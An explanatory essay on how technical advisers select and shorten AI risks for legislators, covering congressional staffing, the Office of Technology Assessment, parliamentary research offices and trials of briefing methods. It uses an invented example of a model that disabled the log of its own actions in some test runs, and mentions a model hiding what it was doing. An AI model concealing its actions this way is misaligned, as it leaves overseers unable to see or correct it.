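# How Technical Advisers Select and Shorten AI Risks for Busy Policymakers

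## Who briefs legislators on AI, and how much time do they have?

Legislative science advice is scientific and technical information provided to parliaments rather than governments. Those who advise on artificial intelligence (AI) include parliamentary researchers, committee aides, companies, academics and campaigners. The legislators they advise also vote on taxes, health care and defence, and few have technical training.

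Much of the advice concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risks specialists describe fall into three broad classes. The first is misuse, when people use a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computer network. The second is malfunction, which is harm that nobody intended. It ranges from a wrong medical answer to loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The third is effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

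No legislator has time to hear about every AI risk, so someone has to select and shorten. Triage means choosing which risks to raise with a policymaker and in what order. An adviser with ten minutes might raise AI-assisted hacking, mention job losses and leave copyright for a later meeting. Compression means shortening a technical finding to a page, a paragraph or a sentence for someone who will not read the original. Fifty pages of test results might become "the model sometimes hid what it was doing". Framing means presenting a risk as a particular kind of problem. For example, one memo might present a model that can help design a virus as a national security problem, while another presents it as an extinction risk.

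Legislators use research in three ways. Conceptual use helps them understand an issue, as when a senator reads how companies test their models and learns why a test can miss a danger. Instrumental use shapes a particular decision. For example, a committee might shorten a reporting deadline in an AI bill after reading how fast earlier incidents spread. In tactical use, a member defends a position already taken, such as by quoting a sceptical study against an AI bill that the member opposed from the start. Anyone who judges a briefing by its results needs to distinguish these uses, because a member can quote a study without having learned anything from it.

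### From a safety report to a member

In an invented but typical case, a company releases a new model with a 200-page safety report. On one page, its researchers state that the model switched off the log of its own actions in 4 out of 100 runs of a test designed to tempt it into misbehaving. This bears on loss of control because people struggle to correct a system whose actions they cannot see. No member of the United States Congress is likely to read that page.

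Two kinds of aide brief members of Congress on AI. Committee staff work for a committee on its subject, while personal staff work for one member on many subjects. Technical knowledge typically comes from the committees, as Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is …* (2026), an article for the news site Transformer. Committee aides write briefings for their committee's members, and each member's personal aides then interpret the briefing and adjust it to the member's priorities.

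In the example, a committee aide preparing a hearing gives the test one paragraph in a ten-page memo. The memo then goes to a legislative assistant in a member's office, who covers AI along with several other subjects. The assistant cuts the paragraph to a sentence and adds a question for the member to ask the company's witness. If the member's district has an air base, the sentence may be about military systems. If the member is known for work on children's issues, the assistant may drop the test and use another page of the memo.

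The assistant's superiors still have to approve the sentence. A legislative director oversees all of the office's policy work, and a chief of staff runs the office and is the member's closest adviser. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who became a Senate aide, described this hierarchy in *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. One or two of the assistants may serve as the office's "science people", often without formal training in science. Kirshenbaum had that training, but she still inherited a portfolio that ranged from clean energy to Superfund sites, which the federal government has listed for toxic clean-up.

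The same finding can reach the office by other routes. Congress has its own support agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes background papers and answers members' questions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. Until 1995 Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment. Fellows, often scientists or engineers whom an outside funder pays to spend a year or so in a congressional office, may read the safety report itself. The company's lobbyists will give their own account of the 4 runs in 100. An academic may write to say the test was unrealistic, and a campaigner may present the result as an early sign of catastrophe. So the member may hear several short versions of the same page from people with different purposes, and the aide has to choose between them without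 having seen the test.

Party control also determines who writes the committee's version. The majority party hires most committee staff, so a change of majority changes which party selects the few AI experts in Congress, as Irwin points out.

Members of the British House of Commons have fewer staff than members of the US Congress. They typically employ four or five people, including those in the constituency, and these staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems. One parliamentary researcher may do the work that an American office divides among a legislative assistant, a legislative director and a chief of staff.

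### How much time and expertise Congress has

The best-known measurement of the shortage comes from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that trains and studies congressional offices. Between August and October 2016, the foundation invited more than 1,900 senior staff in members' personal offices to take an online survey. It covered eleven aspects of their chamber's work, four of them relevant to briefing. Respondents rated how important each aspect was for the chamber to function effectively and how satisfied they were with the chamber's performance. In *State of the Congress*, Goldschmidt (2017) subtracted the share who were "very satisfied" from the share who had answered "very important", and treated the largest gaps as the most urgent problems.

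| Aspect | Very important | Very satisfied | Gap in points | At least somewhat satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge, skills and abilities | 83% | 15% | 68 | 55% |
| Members' time and resources to understand, consider and deliberate policy | 67% | 6% | 61 | 24% |
| Access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch | 81% | 24% | 57 | 68% |
| The chamber's overall capacity and support | 62% | 11% | 51 | 39% |

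The gap is about the same size for time and nonpartisan expertise, but respondents were much more dissatisfied with time. Two thirds were at least somewhat satisfied with the expertise available inside Congress, and 19% were dissatisfied. On members' time to deliberate, 62% were dissatisfied. Senior staff were much more inclined to think that sound analysis was available than that members had time to absorb it. If that is right, an adviser gains little by adding another long paper.

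These numbers warrant some caution because the survey drew only 184 usable responses, a rate of 9.5%. Between 128 and 130 people answered these questions, so the 6% who were "very satisfied" with members' time are about eight people. Four fifths of the respondents worked in the House, and people who feel strongly about the state of Congress may have been more likely to respond. Members themselves answered similarly in an even smaller poll that Goldschmidt cites, which the foundation conducted in 2011 with the Society for Human Resource Management. Half of the 25 representatives surveyed disagreed that they had the time and resources to accomplish their goals. Both surveys took place before most members had given AI any thought.

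The foundation has surveyed staff twice since. The share "very satisfied" with access to nonpartisan expertise rose from 12% in early 2022 to 32% in late 2023, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, says a House committee on modernisation and its successor probably deserve credit. But the two surveys reached different kinds of people, which could explain much of the rise. For 2022, the organisers asked trusted contacts to name exemplary staffers and surveyed the 128 who agreed, according to the method note in the Partnership for Public Service's *State of the Congress 2022* (2022). For 2023, they invited some 2,700 senior staff, including people from that earlier list, and 138 took part. The new percentages also can't be compared with those of 2016, because the later reports leave out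 everyone who gave a neutral answer or did not know.

In 2023, 81% of the senior staff who responded said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job, and 84% felt frustrated at not achieving as much as they would like.

*Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, combines the 2017 and 2019 Congressional Capacity Surveys, which asked nearly 800 congressional staff about their careers, technical knowledge, expertise, policy views and working lives. Their average tenure on Capitol Hill was 3.1 years. About 43% planned to leave by the end of the two-year Congress they were working in, and about a third of legislative staff had not yet served a full Congress. More than 65% worked at least 50 hours a week. The average legislative aide dealt with two to six issue areas every day.

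Salaries for legislative, communications and administrative staff declined after the Congress of 2007–2008, and House funding for hiring office staff fell by 10% between 2013 and 2017. Furnas and LaPira found that staff who had worked longer in Congress knew measurably more about its procedures and about important policy topics. This held in both chambers, regardless of the subjects the aides covered. The job itself may not have taught them everything, since better-informed people may also be more likely to stay. Either way, an adviser who spends a year explaining AI testing to a legislative assistant has a fair chance of having to start again with a new one after the next election.

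A staffer who leaves may come back as a lobbyist. According to a summary of the surveys by LegBranch, a site on congressional capacity, between 40% and 45% of the surveyed staff saw the private sector as their next step, and about half of those wanted to become lobbyists.

More recent evidence suggests that high staff turnover has continued. In *Testimony of Omar Awan*, Awan (2026) told House appropriators in March 2026 that high turnover, lost institutional knowledge and mid-year struggles to meet payroll were all continuing problems. Awan spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative office, most recently as director of strategy, but his testimony includes no turnover figures. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional staff, observed higher staff turnover among Republican members than among Democrats in the Congress elected in 2024.

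Offices have also changed whom they hire. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan sorted thousands of job titles from House spending records into common roles. In 2025, interns and other temporary staff made up about 19% of the workforce capacity of House members' offices, compared with 21% for legislative staff. Permanent junior posts (staff assistants and legislative correspondents or aides) fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574. Legislative assistants usually come from these posts. Interns are a poor substitute as a source of future expertise, since only 13% of those who have served since 2009 stayed in or returned to the House.

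Committees matter more than personal offices for a technical subject, and their staff has shrunk over the decades. In *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, Petersen (2023) counted the names in House telephone directories, a rough but consistent method, and found 1,891 House committee staff in 1977, 2,233 at the peak in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the loss came when a new Republican majority took over in 1995, and committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 that year.

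Total House staff grew by about 5% between 1977 and 2023, but the House lost a large part of the group whose job is to know one subject well. The number of people working for party leaders roughly tripled. The average member's office stayed at about 15 people, but the number in Washington fell from between nine and ten to just over eight, while the number in the district rose. Total Senate staff increased by 22% between 1987 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023).

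Beth Noveck, chief AI strategist for the state of New Jersey, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staff was roughly 40% below its 1980 level and that in-house expertise at CRS, GAO and CBO was 45% below its mid-1970s level (*Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*). Her committee figure agrees well with Petersen's directory counts, which imply that House committee staff fell 41% between 1980 and 2023. Senate committee staff fell less, by about 20% between 1985 and 2015, according to figures Goldschmidt collected.

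Goldschmidt and a colleague had already used the 45% figure for "expert personnel" when they wrote up the 2016 survey for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, so it describes a long decline and probably not a recent one. The figure also doesn't show how much the agencies differed. Between 1985 and the mid-2010s, CRS lost 29% of its staff and GAO lost 41%, while CBO stayed at a little over 200 people.

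Noveck compared these numbers with the volume of mail Congress receives. Americans send it more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 for each voting member. These include views on legislation and requests for Capitol tours or help with federal agencies. Members who ignore them risk losing votes at the next election, so aides have less time to read a paper on AI evaluations.

More money alone may not give Congress the expertise it needs, because an office with a larger budget might hire another press aide before someone who understands machine learning. In *Presidential Capacity*, Lowande and Birdsong (2024) show that many of the usual signs of low capacity in Congress also appear in the White House. Using staff records from 1995 to 2024, they find that presidents tend to prefer people with public relations and media experience to policy experts. They attribute this to the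 fact that presidents, like members of Congress, are politicians who must advertise their work and claim credit for it.

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the Congressional Research Service, a subcommittee member said the agency's budget was $133.6 million a year, or nearly $250,000 for each congressional office, and reported complaints that its services and their delivery did not match the investment.

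In October 2026, Irwin reported that there appeared to be no one employed directly by a member of the House who worked only on AI. The claim does not cover committee staff or the Senate, and no official list records which staff work only on AI. Irwin also reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has sponsored bills on AI incidents and shutdown powers, was recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. In other offices, Moran told Irwin, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

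Moran's position shows why a member might want such a person. The committees that handle most major AI legislation have staff who can explain it, but Moran does not sit on them. Moran sits on the tax and ethics committees and on the select committee on China, which has technology specialists but cannot send a bill to the floor. Most members of the House are in a similar position on most subjects, because they vote on bills studied by committees they don't sit on.

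### How aides decide whom to believe

Aides who cover several subjects and have little time cannot check each technical claim, so they judge the person who brings it. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, examines how senior aides of both parties who work on federal science policy do this. A later article by Kirshenbaum draws on interviews with 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants.

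Nearly all of them described ranking guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofit organisations. None said they would call a scientist first about a scientific question. They turned to whoever was easiest to reach, including colleagues in other offices and lobbyists they already knew. Kirshenbaum, who had spent years in the Senate, had expected party to have a strong influence but was surprised that academic and nonprofit scientists ranked so low.

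One legislative assistant described days full of visitors announcing a crisis, and estimated that 95% of them were not telling the truth. The assistant had to find the other 5%. Someone in that position needs a quick way to tell whose information to trust more than they need additional information, and knowing a person for years provides one. A lobbyist who has been right for ten years and will be back next month has something to lose by misleading the office, while a professor who visits once does not, as far as the aide can tell.

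In a related habit that political scientists call cue-taking, a member who knows little about a bill follows the vote of a colleague who specialises in the subject and shares the member's general outlook. Staff do something similar when they phone the aide of a member on the relevant committee. The habit saves a great deal of time and can work well when the specialist is well informed, but a mistake by one trusted committee aide can spread to many offices that never looked at the evidence. With so few AI specialists in Congress, many members may be relying on the same small group.

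Where aides look for information depends on their experience. A former chief of staff with 17 years of experience told Kirshenbaum about seeking out "lifers", people who know the agencies' secrets and can tell at once when someone is presenting an old policy idea as new. Early-career staff more often turned to CRS or a basic internet search, which covered the substance of an issue but not its political history. Because aides' average tenure is about three years, many of those who first handle a question about AI will be turning to CRS or an internet search.

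Thirty interviews cannot establish how common each habit is, and the aides were describing their own conduct on science in general, not on AI. They may have understated how often a paper or an outside expert changed their minds. Still, the ranking fits the survey evidence on time and the aides' complaints about scientists. Several said that scientists expect data to settle questions that, for the office, also involve the party's position, the district's interests and the history of earlier bills. One said that even on issues that are not partisan, "you're still working for one side".

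Staff of both parties also complained that scientists mostly visit Democratic offices. Kirshenbaum had noticed the same thing while working in the Senate. Visiting scientists rarely named a Republican when asked who else they were seeing that day, even if a Republican represented their own state.

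## How do legislatures' own research offices shorten a technical subject?

A parliament's adviser works for hundreds of members who are trying to defeat one another, while a science adviser in a government department works for one minister in a government with a single programme. In Britain in 2017, more than 400,000 civil servants supported about 120 ministers. The 650 members of the House of Commons and more than 800 members of the House of Lords shared an impartial staff of a few thousand.

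When parliamentary research offices shorten a technical subject, many leave out recommendations to the legislature because their advice has to serve members who will draw opposite conclusions from it. One member may quote a note on AI testing in debate to defend a bill, while an opponent uses the same note to write awkward questions for the minister. Advice to ministers, by contrast, often compares particular policies and favours one.

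### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessment is research done for a legislature on a technology's likely effects and the policy options. The US Congress created an office for it in 1972, after years of complaints that members depended on the executive branch for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees often relied on the same scientists who had designed a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Members who legislate on AI have a similar problem when the best-informed witnesses work for the companies that build it.

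A study at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to authorise it. The staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another to advise the project team. The finished report set out options for Congress without recommending one. By the early 1990s a typical assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses, according to *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. OTA published about 750 documents in all, including shorter background papers and memoranda, but the long report remained its main product.

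Both parties came to trust the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), though it took most of a decade. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, prioritized staying out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. This history comes from *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps OTA's archive and supports reviving the agency.

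In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributed this neutrality to the structure of Congress, challenging the common assumption that experts who enter politics end up taking sides. An adviser with a single master, such as a president, gains by supporting that master's policies. But two parties and dozens of committees had some say over OTA's future, and a minority could become the majority after any election. Recommending one side's policy would have made an enemy of the other, so OTA's safest strategy was to offer options and keep the staff's opinions out of the report.

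On this account, the agency's staff could have political views, but they had a strong reason to hide them. An office might therefore lose its neutrality if one party gained control of its budget or director. The history of a single agency can't establish this, but research on congressional staff fits it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites a study in which congressional staff of both parties trusted the work of Congress's support agencies. Even the most ideological staff trusted the agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views.

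### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped funding OTA as part of a broader effort to shrink government. Critics mainly argued that the office duplicated work Congress could request from other bodies, such as the National Academies, universities and what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some also complained that it was biased, expensive and slow to produce reports, according to the Congressional Research Service.

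The calendar helps explain the complaint about speed. If a committee requested an 18-month assessment three months into a two-year Congress, the study would arrive with three months left, which is little time to write and pass a bill. The chair who requested it might also be about to lose the post. The delay would be worse for frontier AI, because companies would have replaced the models in the study several times before anyone read it.

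OTA's long studies were useful beyond the published reports because they left the office with staff who knew a subject well. During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and used their modelling expertise to help a House and a Senate committee understand what different provisions would do. An office that only answers urgent questions may find it harder to build such knowledge.

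Another weakness was that OTA served few members. Tudor and Warner point out that about a quarter of its studies went to committees whose chairs sat on its board. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *Demand is the Hard Part*, attributing OTA's closure to a lack of demand. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion piece for The American Prospect, instead blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and conservative hostility to independent expertise.

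These explanations are compatible. The majority had promised to cut government, most members did not use OTA, and the vote to defund it followed party lines. OTA's neutrality may even have made it easier to close, because neither party could count on its reports for support.

### Shorter formats in London, Bern and Washington

The British Parliament has a much smaller office that writes much shorter briefings. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began outside Parliament with money from sponsors and later became an office of both Houses. Its first director, Michael Norton, concluded from the move that being close to members was valuable. POST's staff propose topics, and a board oversees the choice. The author of a briefing, often a doctoral student on a three-month fellowship, reads the published research and interviews people from universities, industry, government and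 campaign groups. Outside experts review the draft. The finished briefing, called a POSTnote, is traditionally four pages long. It contains no recommendations, an omission POST considers essential to its reputation for impartiality.

POST saves time mainly by summarising existing research. The Swiss office, TA-Swiss, commissions new studies. Its staff develop the questions under a steering committee, and the office then hires an outside research group. The group writes a long technical report, which students and specialists are the most likely to read. Once the research is complete, TA-Swiss also publishes a short version for legislators and the general public. Its reports can include recommendations, and some of its projects involve ordinary citizens.

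In France, the politicians who sit on the parliamentary office, OPECST, choose the topics and help prepare and present the reports. A member who has spent months on a study of AI is more likely to understand the subject and raise it with colleagues than one who received four pages by email. But readers may doubt that a report is impartial when its authors will later vote on the subject. The three offices also measure success differently. Some count how often members use their work and others look at media coverage, so their records can't be used to determine which method has the most influence.

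In Washington, GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) both publish two-page papers. GAO's technology assessment team, created in 2019, mostly writes long assessments for committees, drawing on interviews, published research and meetings of experts. These take time to start and to write. A Senate aide who had asked for a study of facial recognition expected GAO to need six to eight months just to staff the project, and told researchers, "I'm doing my own research for now." GAO's Science & Tech Spotlights are much quicker to read. Each uses the same headings to explain what a technology is, how it works and how mature it is, and then covers opportunities, challenges and questions for policymakers.

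The Congressional Research Service (CRS) calls its two-page papers In Focus. Analysts choose subjects with members' questions and pending bills in mind, and colleagues review each paper before publication. CRS makes no recommendations. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, for which researchers consulted more than 140 people in and around Congress, reports that congressional staff know CRS for compiling research quickly and effectively and for documenting the history of earlier bills. However, Tudor and Warner argue that CRS relies almost entirely on written sources, which makes it poorly suited to emerging technologies on which little reliable writing exists.

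CRS's way of staying neutral also limits what a hurried reader can learn. The summary of its history of OTA presents views one after another as "some critics asserted" and "others asserted". Each sentence is accurate, and neither party could object to it, but a reader can't tell from the summary how many people held each view or which complaints the evidence supports. If a paper on AI treated loss of control this way, an aide would learn that experts disagree but might not learn why.

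### What two pages on AI include and omit

GAO published *Science & Tech Spotlight: Generative AI* in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content at a user's request. GAO explained in two pages that these systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, described uses in fields such as medicine and law, and set out the main challenges. These included false answers that sound credible, deliberate disinformation, unresolved copyright questions, and the danger that users would enter sensitive government information. The paper closed with questions for policymakers, such as what standards could help evaluate the accuracy and fairness of a model's responses.

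GAO gave much less detail about misuse. It mentioned in one sentence that generative AI could help produce new chemical weapons, but did not say whether a model had already proposed such a compound, whether anyone could make it, or how much the AI would add to what a chemist could do without it. An aide would need to know these things before deciding whether to raise the risk with a member. GAO did not discuss loss of control. It also did not rank the challenges, so the paper could help an aide understand the subject but was less useful for deciding which ones to prioritize.

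GAO expressed uncertainty mainly with words such as "could" and "may". It did not use calibrated language, in which each term for likelihood or confidence is tied to a stated range or standard of evidence. "Could" can describe both a harm that is likely within a year and one that is barely possible. By contrast, GAO stated without qualification that generative AI systems are not cognitive and lack human judgment, although researchers disagree about how far such systems reason. A hurried reader might have come away more certain of that statement than of any of the paper's claims about risk.

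### What replaced OTA, and how reviewers judged it

No single body took over OTA's work in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes how Congress had GAO carry out pilot technology assessments from 2002. GAO completed 16 assessments by 2019 and then created a dedicated team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. Between 2019 and 2022 it produced 46 publications, nearly three times the number of assessments GAO had completed in the previous 17 years, but the 46 include two-page explainers as well as assessments.

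In 2018 Congress had the Congressional Research Service (CRS) commission a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how government works. The academy recommended strengthening CRS and the Government Accountability Office and adding a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser. It found gaps in several services, including short- and medium-term reports, early warning of new technologies and personal advice from experts. The American Institute of Physics reported that the people the academy interviewed wanted a "standing roster of experts" to replace the contact lists that various offices kept.

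Congress followed only half of this advice. Takano (2024), a California Democrat who leads the effort to revive OTA, told House appropriators that Congress gave CRS and GAO more money for science and technology but did not create the adviser's office. The academy had decided not to evaluate reopening OTA because Congress was already building up GAO's team. Its review therefore offers little evidence on whether a revived OTA would have worked better.

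Tudor and Warner judged the new team more harshly. They expected it to produce long reports like OTA's, which members had found too slow. They also thought GAO was too distant from the daily work of members' offices, and that its main job of auditing federal programmes would compete with legislators' needs. In their view, Congress had plenty of information but lacked the capacity to absorb it, which agrees with senior staff's complaints about members' time. They proposed a new office inside Congress that would do quick jobs such as checking the technical content of draft bills. But their brief appeared only a few months after GAO set up the team, so they were judging its plans more than its results.

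By 2023 the Brennan Center for Justice had more evidence and was more favourable. It called the team's expansion "a critical step" and proposed giving the team a hub to find outside experts, screen them for conflicts of interest and connect them with members. All these reviewers relied heavily on interviews with people who work in or near Congress. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what staff want, but they do not show whether reading a GAO paper improved members' understanding of the subject or changed their votes.

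### Proposals to rebuild the capacity

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it and reappointing its board and advisory council. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left it out. House members requested the same sum in a 2025 letter (Takano, Beyer and colleagues, 2025). All 34 members who endorsed it were Democrats, according to the newspaper Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

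Three more detailed proposals followed in 2026. In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, published two draft bills, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* and the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*. On 29 October, Takano and four other representatives introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology.

| Proposal | What it would establish | Main duties | Funding in the proposal |
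|---|---|---|---|
| Tech FUTURES Act | A legal basis for GAO's existing team, for ten years at first | Assessments, policy options, concise memos, early warning of new technologies, a fellowship programme | $13.4 million a year |
| Tech CONNECT Act | An Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor | Assessments on request, monthly briefings, help for committees in hiring technical staff | None specified |
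| H.R. 10946 | A Congressional Office of Technology | Answers within two weeks, reports on emerging technologies | None specified |

Supporters argue that without such an office, Congress relies for technical advice on people with a stake in the answer. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Max Moran. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn points to a draft AI bill that company lobbyists were circulating. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An aide may have nobody independent to ask whether any test could show such a risk in advance.

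The Brennan Center for Justice describes how Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a virtual border fence of sensors, cameras and radar that did not work properly. There were signs of technical trouble by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on assurances from the contractor, Boeing, that the technology was proven. Independent engineers might have caught the problem, though members might not have listened to them.

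Sean Casten, a sponsor of H.R. 10946, gave a more personal reason in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He feels able to evaluate energy technologies but does not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity.

Opponents of a new office repeat some of the arguments of 1995. They say that GAO, CRS and outside experts already do this work, that Congress is meant to consist of generalists, and that Congress would waste public money by spending more on itself. The duplication argument is stronger now, because GAO's team did not exist when Congress closed OTA. The Federation of American Scientists replies in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and CRS has to cover every subject before Congress, while the new office would combine quick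 answers with deeper studies of technology.

A quick answer may be harder to keep neutral. OTA earned trust by putting opponents on the same panel and letting them argue over a study for months, which an office with two weeks to answer cannot do. It could draw on earlier long studies, as OTA's staff did during the Clean Air Act debates, but a new office would have none at first. Its staff might also change quickly. They could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry, serving for up to a year, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Members of both parties would want to know whether an adviser on AI regulation planned to return to an AI company.

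The Tech CONNECT draft raises Bimber's question of how many masters an adviser has. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser for five years from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's team. Both officers normally belong to the majority party in their chamber, so a party that controlled both chambers could fill the post alone. Either chamber could also remove the adviser by its own resolution. The draft requires a choice "without regard to political affiliation", but it has no equivalent of OTA's board, which was split evenly between the parties. It also calls for technology industry leaders to contribute to the monthly briefings, which would give companies another route to members.

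H.R. 10946 has one Republican among its five original sponsors, Jay Obernolte of California. Earlier attempts to restore OTA's funding failed in votes almost entirely along party lines, so even one Republican sponsor matters. But the bill has very little time, because it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

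## What makes a briefing useful, and how well has that been tested?

Most advice on briefing politicians comes from asking them what they like. Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues based *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, a guide for scientists, on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 congressional staff from both parties. They also surveyed more than 600 scientists and reviewed hundreds of scholarly works.

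The guide strongly emphasizes the ask, the specific action a briefer requests of a policymaker. It advises visitors to choose one before the meeting and state it clearly at the start. The ask need not be a new law. Suhay and colleagues list 16 other actions an official can take, such as writing to the head of an agency, cosponsoring a bill or asking a witness a particular question at a hearing.

They also advise visitors to bring a single page and memorise five-minute and one-minute versions of the argument, the shorter one in case time runs short. Examples should come from the member's district or committee work. A story about one person or town can help if it is typical and is followed by figures showing that. Aides often check a short paper for signs that they can trust it, such as peer-reviewed citations, a longer supporting report and information about who funded the work. Advice has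 the most effect while someone is still drafting the bill, and much less once a committee has approved it. Offices most trust people who have been useful to them over time.

In the invented safety report, a model switched off its own log in 4 of 100 runs. An adviser following the guide might ask the member to put one question about that test to the company's witness and leave behind a page that cites the full report.

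Suhay and colleagues concluded that most policymakers hold universities, scientific societies and government laboratories in high regard, but the aides whom Kirshenbaum interviewed ranked universities below lobbyists. Both accounts could be true, since an aide may respect a professor and still call a lobbyist who is easier to reach. State legislators in California described a similar gap between what they wanted and what they got. One interviewee in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* wished that academics would make contact more often, so that evidence would drive bill ideas "instead of lobbyists".

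### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

The people who agree to such interviews may not be typical. According to the National Academies, the American University project team planned to find members and staff through its own networks and select them partly by how relevant science was to their legislation. It hoped to include sceptics of science as well as advocates, but members who never see scientists were probably still less likely to take part.

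A politician can say which briefings were pleasant or memorable, but can't easily say what would have happened without them. A member who fondly remembers a story about a constituent might have voted the same way after reading a table. Few politicians are likely to tell an interviewer that they ignore evidence or have no interest in public opinion. Yet Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment with state legislators and concluded that most of them did not care about learning what the public thought.

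Research on congressional aides points to another problem: "useful" can mean useful for winning an argument. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues compared legislative staff with science and engineering fellows. Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers held in-depth interviews with 16 aides, then structured interviews with 42 House and Senate staff, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*. Aides said scientific information was relevant to more than 90% of the issues they worked on, the team reported in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, in Issues in Science and Technology. But they used it more often to support a position the office had already taken than to help form one.

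Akerlof and colleagues had expected the fellows to differ from other staff, since fellows understand the science and have a year to explore an issue. The fellows did meet fewer obstacles, but they used science to defend settled positions in almost exactly the same proportion as the other staff. Compared with aides who were defending a policy, those still forming one complained more about difficult presentation and about lack of time, contacts and access. So an aide who asks for one page with a local figure may be trying to understand a risk or may just need a line for a speech.

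A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Researchers choose at random who receives a briefing, then compare what the two groups do. Because the choice is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Such trials are scarce. *Research evidence communication for policy-makers*, a literature review, found that most strategies for communicating evidence appeared in only one study.

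### A trial with 96 congressional offices

*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports the first randomised trial of this kind in the US Congress. The trial began in early 2019 and dealt with child and family policy. The researchers randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to a control group that received publicly available research-based material.

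In offices that received the programme, a trained associate first asked staff about their goals and what evidence they needed. The team then formed groups of researchers with matching expertise, taught them how Congress works and what lobbying rules allow, and arranged meetings with the staff. The meetings could lead to fact sheets, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The aim was for offices to keep calling the researchers afterwards.

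About six months after a first survey, staff answered eight questions on how much they valued different uses of research. Staff in the treated offices valued using research to understand issues 7% more than staff in the control offices did. Crowley and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how much they valued research for making particular decisions or for defending positions already taken.

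The 7% result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.04, so a difference this large would appear about one time in 25 if the programme had no effect. The researchers tested three kinds of use, and if those tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching that level by luck is about one in nine. The treated staff had also just received months of free help from people who care about research, so some may have answered to please them. The distinction between the kinds of use was also blurry. For example, treated staff were more likely to endorse the statement that evidence "should be used as a basis for making policy decisions", which sounds closer to shaping a decision than to understanding an issue.

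The second result is based on the bills offices introduced, not on what staff said about themselves. In the six months after the programme began, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language. Treated offices were about 23% more likely than control offices to introduce at least one bill with research language, and about 21% less likely to introduce one without it. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. During the trial, they did not differ in how likely they were to introduce any bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed what the bills contained rather than how many offices introduced them.

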